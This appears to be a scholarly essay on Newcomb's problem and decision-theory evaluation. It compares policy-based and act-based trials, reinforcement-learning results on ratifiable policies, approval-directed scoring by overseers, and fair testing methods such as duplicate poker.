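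A trial needs facts about what happens to people, but Nozick's original description of Newcomb's problem mentions only the agent's great confidence in the predictor, which doesn't establish who gets rich. Greene therefore supposes that the agent's probabilities match the real chances, and then works out the average results. Without this step, a theory could fail the trial just because its followers were misinformed, as a flu treatment could fail because the patients never had flu.

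The result depends on the independent variable. If the experimenter sets the act and holds the forecast fixed, two-boxing earns everyone $1,000 more. If he only observes what people do and lets the forecast vary with their choices, one-boxers are richer, but this correlation doesn't show that one-boxing made them richer. If he sets the policy and lets the predictor respond to it, one-boxers are richer because of their policy. The table adds the case where a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke.

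| | Opaque box | Two transparent boxes | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the act, hold the forecast or gene fixed | Two-box | Two-box | Smoke |
| Observe acts, leave the forecast or gene free | One-box | Two-box | Abstain |
| Set the policy, let its effects follow | One-box | One-box | Smoke |

Someone who only observes acts gets a different answer when the boxes are transparent than when they are opaque, because he is then comparing people who have seen the same contents. In the smoking case, he finds that abstainers are healthier, unless people can already tell from their desire to smoke whether they have the gene. An experimenter who sets people's policies finds that smokers do better, because no policy can change a person's genes.

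Greene concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers can agree that only effects matter but disagree about which effects matter. A one-boxer may be thinking about the effects of her policy. He thinks this also explains why many intelligent people, particularly in fields related to artificial intelligence, would take only one of two transparent boxes.

Testing policies can also help where tests of acts give no stable result. In an example Greene takes from Ahmed, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit, and waits for him there. As with Chloe's two doors, whichever city the man leans towards, the other looks better. For $1, he can let a coin toss that Death cannot foresee decide. Half the people who pay survive, and nearly everyone who doesn't pay dies, so the better policy is to pay. It is less clear that the *act* of paying has any advantage, because travelling to a given city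 seems to have the same effects with or without the coin, apart from the lost dollar.

Greene offers a reason to test policies when we want to know which acts are rational. False beliefs, poor abilities and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, but he finds it odd to say that rationality can too. He suggests that if we remove all differences in goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, the people who do best should be the most rational. A two-boxer can agree and still say that Eva had better luck than Casey, since her box was usually full. Greene has to answer that the full box was an effect of Eva's policy and therefore not luck, and whether this is true depends on the predictor.

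### Does the forecast respond to the policy?

Greene thinks the meaning of an "accurate" predictor implies that people with a one-boxing policy tend to get the million. Sjölander's causal model shows that the predictor must also remain accurate after we change people's policies. A predictor who relies on age, sex and education would not remain accurate, because changing people's policies doesn't change those facts.

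Sjölander distinguishes three measures an evaluator might use. E(U | A = a) is the average utility of people who actually choose act *a*, and E(U(a)) is the average if an outside intervention made everyone choose *a*. Both compare acts without reference to the theory that led people to act. To compare theories, he uses E(U(d)), the average utility if everyone followed decision theory *d*. A legislator might want to know this before deciding which theory to promote. Sjölander says that the right measure depends on the perspective we adopt, so the legislator's question need not be the same as that of a person facing the boxes.

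He proves that the legislator should prefer causal to evidential decision theory under two assumptions. The first is that people's beliefs about the quantities their theory uses are correct, and the second is that the theory affects their utility only through their acts. The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor responds to the theory itself. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast is higher if everyone follows causal decision theory than if everyone follows evidential decision theory. With a small prize *x* and a large prize *z*, causal decision theory earns more if and only if

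Δ < x / z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, so agents who follow causal decision theory earn more only if the choice of theory has almost no effect on the forecast.

Greene can accept this, because he treats a case as a smoking case rather than a Newcomb problem if the agent's theory has no effect on the hidden condition. So his approach would recommend two-boxing against Neal's predictor, who sorts people into categories.

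One-boxing every time may not be the best policy, even against a predictor who does respond to policies. Sjölander also considers policies of taking both boxes with some probability. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for anyone more likely than not to one-box. Someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time will always find the million and will average $1,000,490, which is $490 more than Eva would get from this predictor.

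Under Sjölander's own proposal, *personal decision theory*, each agent maximises what she expects her act to bring her, rather than what it would bring people on average. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest. Causal reasoners, as he defines them, would all smoke, while followers of his theory would smoke only if it was good for them. Under his two assumptions, no theory does better. But the first assumption is very demanding here, since each person must know exactly what every act would bring her. In Newcomb's problem, his theory recommends two-boxing and loses its guarantee for the same reason causal decision theory does.

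### When the trial starts

A policy can influence a forecast only if the agent has it before the predictor makes the forecast, so defenders of the policy view have to say when the trial starts. As Greene restates it, Gauthier proposes that an agent should do something now if it was part of the best plan at some earlier time. Gauthier does not say which earlier time counts, but the best plan was to one-box if that time was before the forecast and to two-box if it was after.

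McClennen judges a policy from the time when the agent resolved to follow it. But people in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the predictor only after he has made his forecast, so they had no chance to make a resolution before then, and on McClennen's theory they should take both boxes. Meacham's proposal doesn't require an actual resolution. He proposes that agents follow the complete strategy they would have chosen for themselves with their initial beliefs, before they had any evidence.

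Greene doubts that this works if we evaluate strategies by their effects. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent without evidence would not know whether that moment had passed, and one-boxing is the better strategy only if there is enough chance that it has not. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual prizes, she should one-box if that chance is more than about 0.001. It is hard to see how someone with no evidence could arrive at such a probability.

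Greene starts the trial when the agent is first able to adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made his forecast before she was born, her theory cannot have influenced it, and a trial that included the forecast would test whatever produced her instead of her own rationality. Meacham highlights this version of the problem because a causal reasoner would end up poor in it even if she could bind herself to any plan. Greene's restriction follows from his interest in effects, but it makes the test depend heavily on when the forecast was made. An agent who sees the same boxes and trusts the predictor equally either way may wonder why the date matters.

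Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) avoid the problem in *Functional Decision Theory* because they do not think the forecast has to be an effect of the agent's policy. They compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which give the same answer to a sum though neither influences the other. If the predictor has worked out what the agent's decision function will recommend, his forecast depends on that function no matter when he made it.

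### Which problems are fair?

However we run the trial, someone can design a problem that makes a silly policy profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends the option whose name comes first alphabetically. Its followers will be rich if a predictor pays them for following it. They regard such problems as unfair for rewarding people for their decision procedure. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem.

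Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair, since the predictor does not care why someone takes one box as long as she does so predictably. Greene responds similarly to the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality, arguing that the predictor pays people he expects to one-box and would do so even if one-boxing were rational. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory appears to do better than both of its rivals in fair problems, and report that they could not construct an intuitively fair one where it does worse. This is weaker than a proof, because it depends on the problems they thought of and on an informal notion of fairness.

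The distinction gives the right answer in Bluecomb, where an observer gives a million dollars to people with blue eyes. The outcome depends on something other than behaviour, so the problem is unfair and Blue's wealth does not support her policy. Greene's trial gives the same answer without appealing to fairness. If we taught Green to take one box, she would still have green eyes and would get $1,000 less.

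Schwarz's dinner is different because only causal reasoners get the good menu. If we converted an evidentialist early enough, she would eat better, so a trial of policies would favour causal decision theory. To avoid this result, Greene excludes any problem where the conditions for reward essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. He compares such problems to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the treatment.

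But suppose the host instead gives the good menu to guests who he predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His rule no longer mentions a theory, so Greene's condition does not seem to exclude it. Yudkowsky and Soares do exclude it, because the host is rewarding guests for what they would do in a different problem. Now suppose he puts a biscuit beside each plate and has cooked a good dinner only for guests he expected to leave the biscuit. This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and it is fair by their standard.

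Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a difficulty with that standard. They describe a rule that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona, their follower of functional decision theory, does. The rule depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. They think this is unfair to her, but they do not know how to say in general what makes a rule fair. A rule about acts can therefore single out one theory if that theory's followers act differently from everyone else.

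Showing that the predictor is fair answers only one of the two-boxers' complaints, that it punishes causal reasoners for their theory. A guest with a biscuit beside her plate can accept that the predictor is fair and still point out that the host has finished cooking, so leaving the biscuit will not improve her dinner.

### A good policy and a rational act

The main objection to the policy view is that a policy may be the best one to adopt even if some of the acts it prescribes are irrational. Parfit raises this objection against Gauthier with a case from Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees him take it and realises that threats are now useless. Before the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants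 to preserve them. These acts achieve nothing, since the robber already knows about the drug. But they come from the most useful disposition the man could have had, so Gauthier has to call them rational.

A defender of the policy view can avoid this conclusion by separating the drug's two effects. A policy specifies what to do in each situation separately, so the man's best policy would be to ignore the robber's threats and leave his manuscripts alone. If he can ignore threats only by going mad, then burning the manuscripts is a side effect of the drug and not part of the policy.

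This does not help with another of Parfit's examples. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's intentions. One of them becomes disposed to carry out his threats, hoping to make the other his slave. She protects herself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. In a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If she acts on her disposition and ignores the threat, they will both die.

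Gauthier at first accepted that she should refuse. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then supposed that the disposition had once saved her life, and that a rescue party had just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, she should still let herself be killed over a coconut. Gauthier could instead require that having the disposition benefits her when she acts. But it would then be rational to break a promise as soon as being trustworthy stopped benefiting the agent, and he would lose his defence of morality. He would also lose the case for one-boxing, because once the predictor has made his forecast, a disposition to one-box only costs the agent $1,000.

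Gauthier had a similar dispute with Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Lewis agreed that intending to retaliate could be rational, since it might prevent an attack, but he denied that retaliating would be rational if deterrence failed. Gauthier replied that people who accept a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit held that the policy requires only the intention, because nobody retaliates if the policy succeeds. Where a useful disposition does lead to harmful acts, he regarded them as unwelcome side effects.

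Parfit's distinction also appears in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post quotes Yudkowsky's principle that a rational person never envies someone else's mere choices. Casey might reasonably envy Blue's eyes, but on this principle something has gone wrong if she envies Eva for a choice she could have made herself. A commenter adds that actions only arise from dispositions, so an agent cannot reliably be the kind of person who takes one box and then take two.

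Two-boxers can answer both points. Casey envies what was in Eva's box, but copying Eva's choice today would leave Casey $1,000 poorer. On the commenter's point, Parfit already accepts that someone who makes herself trustworthy must expect to keep promises even when keeping them leaves her worse off. If she can't have a useful disposition without also acting against her interests, the disposition may still be worth having, but this does not make the act rational.

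Functional decision theory removes the gap between judging acts and judging policies by giving the agent only one thing to evaluate. Whenever she acts, she asks what would follow if her decision function had a different output, including how the predictor would respond. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays her $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Evidential and causal reasoners pay, so she blackmails them. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly doesn't run the program.

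Now suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009.

| | Chance of blackmail | Loss if blackmailed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | 0.09% | $1,000,000 | $900 |

Refusing is better by $100 on average, so Fiona refuses even with the letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. She then loses a million dollars that she could have saved by paying a thousand. If the chance of a mistake were above 0.1%, she would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such conclusions are odd, but they think it is advantageous to be an agent who decides this way. Parfit could agree about the advantage and still think that Fiona acts irrationally, as the woman on the island would if she died for a coconut.

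*Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends a repaired version of Gauthier's view. It holds that intuitions about particular cases give no strong reason to prefer either this view or causal decision theory, and argues instead that the view better serves the purposes for which people commonly use a notion of rationality. This approach seems promising, but those purposes differ. A legislator, or a programmer training a learning algorithm, chooses policies before the situations arise and has good reason to count what Fiona saves by rarely receiving letters, whereas a friend advising her after the letter has come does not have that reason.

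Weatherson connects this difference to the argument from riches. Following Peter Hammond, he calls a theory consequentialist if it evaluates a choice only by what can still follow from it. He thinks his signalling game makes it more likely that no consequentialist theory, evidential or causal, can use the argument coherently. His objection does not apply to functional decision theory because its followers also count outcomes that are no longer possible, which is why Fiona refuses to pay a blackmailer who has already made her mistake.

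## What training on realised reward selects

If a trained program ever faces Newcomb's problem, its training will have settled how many boxes it takes, even if its programmer never asked whether one-boxing is rational. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more. The process usually uses this realised reward as its selection signal, the quantity that determines which policies it keeps or strengthens. Since one-boxers end up richer, training may produce them, but this depends on what the process gives credit to and how the predictor works.

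### Crediting actions and ranking policies

Reward can guide training in at least two ways. With *action credit*, training estimates the average reward that follows each action and makes actions with higher estimates more likely. With *whole-policy ranking*, it runs several complete policies, adds up the reward each one collects, and keeps the one with the highest total.

A constructed example shows how the two procedures can disagree. A program faces Newcomb's problem many times with the usual prizes, and its policy is a single number p, the probability that it takes only the opaque box. Suppose first that the predictor foresees each act with 90% accuracy, even when the program randomises. One-boxing then earns an average of $900,000 and two-boxing an average of $101,000, whatever p is, so action credit pushes p towards 1. The policy as a whole earns an average of $101,000 + p × $799,000,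 which is also highest when p is 1, so both procedures favour one-boxing in this case.

Now suppose the predictor can read the program's policy but cannot foresee the outcome of its randomising on a given day. He fills the opaque box with probability p, so the box is equally likely to be full whichever act the program performs.

| Chance of one-boxing (p) | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing | Average for the whole policy |
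|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $751,000 | $750,250 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.25 | $250,000 | $251,000 | $250,750 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Whole-policy ranking compares the figures in the last column and selects p = 1. Action credit compares the two middle figures within a row, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row. If the program plays a long batch of rounds at p = 0.5, two-boxing will have the higher average, so the process will lower p, perhaps to 0.4, and do the same after the next batch. Each reduction of 0.1 costs the program $99,900 per round, but the averages for both actions fall by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal the loss. The program ends up always taking both boxes and collecting $1,000.

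This drift could be very slow. At p = 0.5, a typical reward is about $500,000 from the average, so the program would need about two million rounds of each action before a $1,000 difference was twice its standard error.

The result also depends on the process using only rounds played under the current policy. Suppose it instead pools 1,000 rounds played at p = 0.9 with 1,000 played at p = 0.1. The average after one-boxing is now $820,000 and the average after two-boxing is $181,000, although two-boxing averaged $1,000 more within each batch. As with Neal's two categories of people, most of the one-boxing happened where the box was usually full. A program that learns from old records can therefore shift back towards one-boxing.

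So the comparison that action credit makes depends on the predictor. With the first predictor, it compares rounds in which the box tended to have different contents, as the evidentialist does, and with the second it compares rounds in which the box was equally likely to be full, as the causal reasoner does. Whole-policy ranking lets the predictor respond to each policy, as in the version of Greene's trial where the experimenter sets the policy.

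### Which policies a learner can settle on

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied how actions are credited with reward when rewards may depend on a program's policy as well as on what it does. In one example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers cannot tell which style it is using, so the careful days look better, with fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are always careful, drivers may cut in front of them more often. The experiment does not capture this response because it measures the effect of driving carefully for a day rather than the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

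In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are smaller and the predictor knows the policy's probabilities but not which act it will produce. One-boxing yields 10 or 0, and two-boxing yields 15 or 5. In both cases, the chance of the higher amount equals the policy's probability of one-boxing. Two-boxing yields 5 more whatever the prediction, yet the policy with the highest expected reward is to always one-box. Bell and colleagues think this kind of predictor is more realistic for AI systems, because a program can randomise in a way that outsiders cannot foresee, while anyone who has its source code may know the probabilities. They note that the more common version, where the predictor foresees the act itself, can be treated as an ordinary learning problem.

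The programs they study are *value-based*, meaning that they store an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation and choose actions by these estimates. The main theorem concerns a program that increasingly takes only the actions with the highest estimates, and whose estimates become accurate if it settles on a policy. Any policy that such a program settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that each action the policy takes has the highest expected reward, given that the program follows the policy. If some other action had a higher expected reward under the policy, accurate estimates would eventually reflect this, and the program would move away from the policy.

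The theorem covers several standard methods, including Q-learning and SARSA, if the program keeps trying every action, its estimates adjust at a suitable rate, and rewards change continuously with the policy. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in this version of Newcomb's problem, so a program that meets these conditions cannot settle on the policy that would earn it the most.

If the program stops exploring, it can settle on one-boxing, because it has no accurate estimate of what two-boxing would pay and so no reason to switch. Bell and colleagues prove that even these programs must satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions they continue to take pay equally well. A program that always takes the same action satisfies this trivially. But in some problems, the best policy mixes two actions that do not pay equally well, and no program of this kind can settle on that policy, whether it explores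 or not.

There can also be several ratifiable policies, some of which earn much more than others. Suppose a program plays a coordination game against an opponent who draws each move from the same policy. The program gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so is always choosing B, because a program that occasionally tries A meets an opponent who is almost certainly playing B. Choosing A a third of the time is also ratifiable, and averages only two-thirds. Two copies of the same learning program could therefore earn different amounts because of chance events early in training, and the copy that earned more would not have used a better learning method.

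### Training that never settles

Bell and colleagues prove that every problem in their setting has a ratifiable policy if the rewards and the transitions between situations change continuously with the policy. But a program may not find one. In their version of Death and the two cities, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the program, which gets 10 if it avoids him and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the only ratifiable policy. A common kind of learner, called *ε-greedy*, takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except for a small chance of exploring. It can never settle on an even mixture because it always strongly favours one city.

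A *softmax* learner can mix actions, because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. A temperature setting controls how strongly the learner favours the action with the highest estimate, and the temperature is usually lowered during training. Bell and colleagues tested this learner in a version where going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 even if Death is there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability two-thirds. They ran at least 20,000 simulations at each of many cooling speeds and measured the results after 5,000 rounds. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

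However, they also constructed a problem with three actions where softmax learners almost surely never settle. Choosing all three equally often is the only ratifiable policy, but a learner that gets close to it tends to move away again. They suspect the same is true of a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent picks moves with the learner's own probabilities and a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. Their proof does not cover this game, but in five runs with an ε-greedy learner, the learner kept switching between moves in cycles that grew longer.

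A program that never settles on a policy may still take each action with a stable long-run frequency. Bell and colleagues show that if such a program almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, any actions it takes with positive long-run frequency must be equally good when each is played all the time. With the usual prizes, one-boxing all the time pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing all the time pays $1,000, so the program cannot divide its rounds between them in any stable proportion.

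But their conditions do not exclude a program that one-boxes in nearly every round without ever settling on that policy. Suppose the program values each action by its average reward over the whole of training. While it mostly one-boxes, its rare trials of two-boxing usually pay $1,001,000, so the average for two-boxing may eventually overtake the average for one-boxing. The program then switches to two-boxing, the predictor leaves the box empty, and a few payments of $1,000 pull the two-boxing average back down. Offsetting each of those payments takes about a thousand more two-boxing trials with a full box, so the program could spend almost all its time one-boxing and collect close to $1,000,000 per round. The drift to $1,000 in the constructed example therefore depends on estimates that track the program's current policy.

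### Learners that end up taking one box

Other work on learning seems to support one-boxing. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that an agent following the "law of effect", which means doing whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems before, ends up acting as evidential decision theory recommends in Newcomb-like problems. He calls the proof trivial, but the result surprises many people, perhaps because learning from experience sounds neutral between the theories. In early experiments, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) tested SARSA and other basic learners on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The programs learned to take the action with the highest expected utility, an approach the paper contrasts with causal decision theory. Mayer and colleagues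 concluded that the choice of what to reward, and how, has the most influence on a program's decisions.

These results are compatible with the theorem about ratifiable policies. Bell and colleagues explain that earlier work usually assigned values to whatever the agent chooses, such as a policy. Their programs choose policies but assign values to single actions. What the agent knows also matters. If an evidential reasoner knew her own probability of one-boxing, and knew that the predictor had responded only to that probability, her act would tell her nothing more about the box. She would then take both boxes, which is also the choice that action credit leads to. If the predictor foresees the act itself, her act remains evidence about the box even when she knows her policy.

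*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes learners that choose between competing hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended option with a promised reward. One way to build such a learner is to hold an auction in every round.

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but it cannot bid more than its current wealth.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder.
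3. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent actually gets.
4. All hypotheses receive small allowances, so that even one with a bad record eventually gets another test.

Suppose the predictor is perfect. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises $1,001,000 pays that amount each time it wins the bidding and gets back only $1,000, so it soon cannot afford to bid. A hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises $1,000,000 always breaks even. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option guarantees some minimum reward whenever the learner takes it, and the learner can identify that option efficiently, the learner will come to earn at least that minimum on average. They infer that such learners one-box in Newcomb's problem.

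The learners also come to take the safe option in a simplified version of the Adversarial Offer. That option pays ½ for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the safe option and nothing otherwise. A learner forgoes a payment of 1 each time it takes the safe option, but it receives nothing when it tries the other.

However, this result is not evidence against the two-boxer's complaint that another option would have paid Eva $1,000 more in the same round. The learning process records only realised reward, so it cannot compare what Eva received with what another option would have paid her in that round. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately define no rewards for options the agent did not take, because such counterfactual rewards lead to paradoxes when the environment contains predictions of the agent.

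### When an overseer assigns the reward

So far the reward has been the money in the boxes. In practice, someone may have to score a program by estimating how well it did. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks what happens when an agent maximises the score it gets from an overseer, who wants the score to reflect the expected value of the outcome. The agent uses a decision theory to choose the act with the best expected score, and the overseer may also use one to calculate the score. Oesterheld leaves out the learning process and assumes the agent already understands its situation, including how the overseer will score it.

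If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, her decision theory doesn't affect the score she gives, because she can learn nothing more about the payoff from the agent's act. The agent therefore gets the best score by making the most money. Its own decision theory determines how it tries to do that, so in Newcomb's problem an evidential agent one-boxes and a causal agent two-boxes.

Now suppose the money goes into a hidden investment and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If she calculates the score evidentially, as the expected payoff *given* the act, one-boxing scores $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. A causal agent will then one-box too, because its act causes the score even though it does not affect what is in the box. If she calculates it causally, two-boxing scores $1,000 more, and an evidential agent will two-box as well.

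| | Evidential overseer | Causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees the payoff | Agent's own theory prevails | Agent's own theory prevails |
| Overseer sees only the act | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |

Once the agent has taken one box, a causal overseer agrees that it has probably made a million dollars. But if her score reflects this belief, she encourages one-boxing, which she considers irrational. She can encourage two-boxing only by reporting a figure other than her best estimate of what the agent earned.

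Suppose she does this, and thinks before the agent acts that the box is as likely to be full as empty. She gives one-boxing a score of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Agents who maximise their scores then take both boxes and make $101,000 on average. One-boxers would make about $900,000 but have lower scores. Ranking the agents by accumulated reward would therefore put the two-boxers first, the reverse of their ranking by money made.

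Real overseers may see both the act and some of its results, and Oesterheld treats his two cases as extremes. He suggests that designers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail should have her assign the score before she observes the outcome. This would make the scores less accurate and could slow down learning. If she also considers the results, the designers must make sure that both the agent and the overseer use the decision theory they want.

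### An agent that evaluates whole policies

One can also build an agent that calculates the value of each policy directly, rather than relying on a learner to arrive at a good one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements such an agent for simple problems. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every possibility a probability and averages over them. An *infra-Bayesian* agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities and chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst case.

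In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy. If he has accuracy α and the agent one-boxes with probability p, he forecasts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p, and a predictor with an accuracy of 50% guesses at random. The agent's average reward is ten times this probability, plus the extra dollar whenever it takes both boxes:

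10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Raising p increases this average if and only if α is above 0.55. The formula gives the following averages for the two simplest policies.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one-boxing | Always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 55% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 90% | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.00 |

Aryal and colleagues simulated the problem at various levels of accuracy and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy, which was to one-box when accuracy was above 55% and two-box when it was below. They also report that the agent behaved optimally in the coordination game and in both versions of the problem with Death, some of which require a mixed policy.

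The Newcomb experiment is a useful check that the program works, but it does not test learning. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues state that it has nothing to learn. The agent one-boxes because its formula lets the forecast vary with p. A program that compared actions at a fixed p would find two-boxing $1 better at every level of accuracy. Worst-case reasoning does not seem to explain the result, since little remains uncertain. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that evidential decision theory also recommends one-boxing here, though they think it does so for the wrong reason. The agent's earnings cannot show which reason is right, because an evidential agent that one-boxed would earn the same.

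Another of their experiments involves learning but no predictor. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, unlike a "safe" one, the better arm also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with a specific one. The table shows the results for agents that always took the arm they currently valued most. The shortfall is how much lower an agent's expected reward was than that of an agent who knew which world it was in.

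| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly expects safety, no better than one with accurate expectations, and typically worse than a Bayesian agent in safe worlds. If an evaluator tested the infra-Bayesian agent against a Bayesian agent that expects safety, and kept the one with the smaller median shortfall, the choice would depend on the test worlds. The evaluator would keep the infra-Bayesian agent if those worlds were mostly risky and the Bayesian agent if they were mostly safe, even though neither agent had changed.

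### When the process rewards a trait

Whole-policy ranking can also favour a policy that contributes nothing to its followers' wealth. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 programs, modelled on Wells's Bluecomb, half carry a marker in their code that has no effect on how they choose. A perfectly reliable observer puts the million in the opaque box for every program with the marker. The programmer happened to write the programs so that most of the marked ones one-box and most of the others two-box.

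| | One-boxers | Their reward | Two-boxers | Their reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 400 | $1,000,000 | 100 | $1,001,000 |
| Unmarked | 100 | $0 | 400 | $1,000 |
| All programs | 500 | $800,000 on average | 500 | $201,000 on average |

Suppose each program leaves copies in proportion to its reward, and the copies inherit its marker and its policy. One-boxers increase from 50% to about 80% of the population in one generation, although one-boxing costs every program $1,000. If the marker's frequencies among one-boxers and two-boxers were swapped, two-boxers would increase to about 80% instead.

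After the first generation, nearly every program has the marker, and two-boxing's 0.1% advantage begins to affect which programs spread. The advantage is so small that two-boxers would need nearly 1,400 generations to become half of the population. If the programmer had selected more harshly, keeping only the 100 richest programs at the start, all of them would have been marked two-boxers, and one-boxing would have disappeared at once.

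Action credit within a single program would avoid this mistake. Each program either has the marker in every round or lacks it in every round, so a program that tries both actions earns $1,000 more by two-boxing. The mistake arises at the population level because the programs being compared differ in the marker as well as in their policies.

If the observer is replaced with a predictor who reads each program's policy and is right 80% of the time, one-boxers again average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, and one-boxers again grow to about 80% of the population in one generation. The programmer can conclude from these figures that the process rewarded programs that one-box, but not why. If she taught the remaining two-boxers to take one box, they would become much richer with the predictor, but each would lose $1,000 with the observer.

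## Comparing trained policies when opportunities differ

The programmer could find out why her one-boxing programs earned more by tossing a coin to decide which programs get the marker. If an observer fills the boxes, one-boxers and two-boxers will carry the marker about equally often, and two-boxers can expect to average $501,000 against the one-boxers' $500,000. If a predictor who reads policies fills them, the marker makes no difference and one-boxers will still earn far more.

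Random assignment meets the equal-opportunity condition only on average. With 500 programs of each kind, luck in who gets the marker would typically shift the gap by about $32,000, enough to hide a $1,000 difference. She would do better to pair each one-boxer with a two-boxer and toss one coin per pair. Both members of a pair then have the same opportunity, and under the observer the two-boxer always earns exactly $1,000 more.

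### Random tests and identical deals

A single program that tries several policies in turn can also give them unequal opportunities. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a program picks a number from a menu in each round and receives that number as its reward. The first policy picks the largest number. The second picks the smallest number above ½ if there is one, and otherwise the largest. For illustration, suppose half the menus offer 0.1 and 0.4, and the other half offer 0.6 and 0.9. If the program tries the first policy only on the low menus and the second only on the high ones, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. If it tries each policy equally often on both kinds of menu, the first averages 0.65 and the second 0.5.

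Alternating between the policies can still be unfair, because the menus might alternate too. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that any fixed schedule of tests is unfair for some sequence of problems. Choosing at random which policy to test avoids this, as long as the random device has no connection with the rewards.

Some card competitions compare players on identical deals. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues explain in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (2006) that in duplicate bridge, every North–South pair plays the same deals against the same opponents, and organisers compare its score only with those of other North–South pairs. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017, adapted the idea for programs. In an illustration from *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), Alice gets the ace and king of spades while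 Bob gets the two and seven of hearts, and then they play the same deal again with the hands swapped. Alice's score is how many more chips she won than Bob did with the same cards, averaged over the two seats.

How much duplicate play reduces the noise in results depends on the players and the game. Davidson, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Baseline*, analysed the 2011 competition and found that in two-player no-limit poker, duplicate play cut the standard error of the average winnings by between 2% and 33%, depending on which programs were playing. *Seeding for Success* (2025) measured wins and losses instead of chips, and found that replaying deals with the seats swapped cut the variance per game in poker from 0.249 to 0.113. The same method made no significant difference in the other tabletop games tested, where the starting position had less effect on who won.

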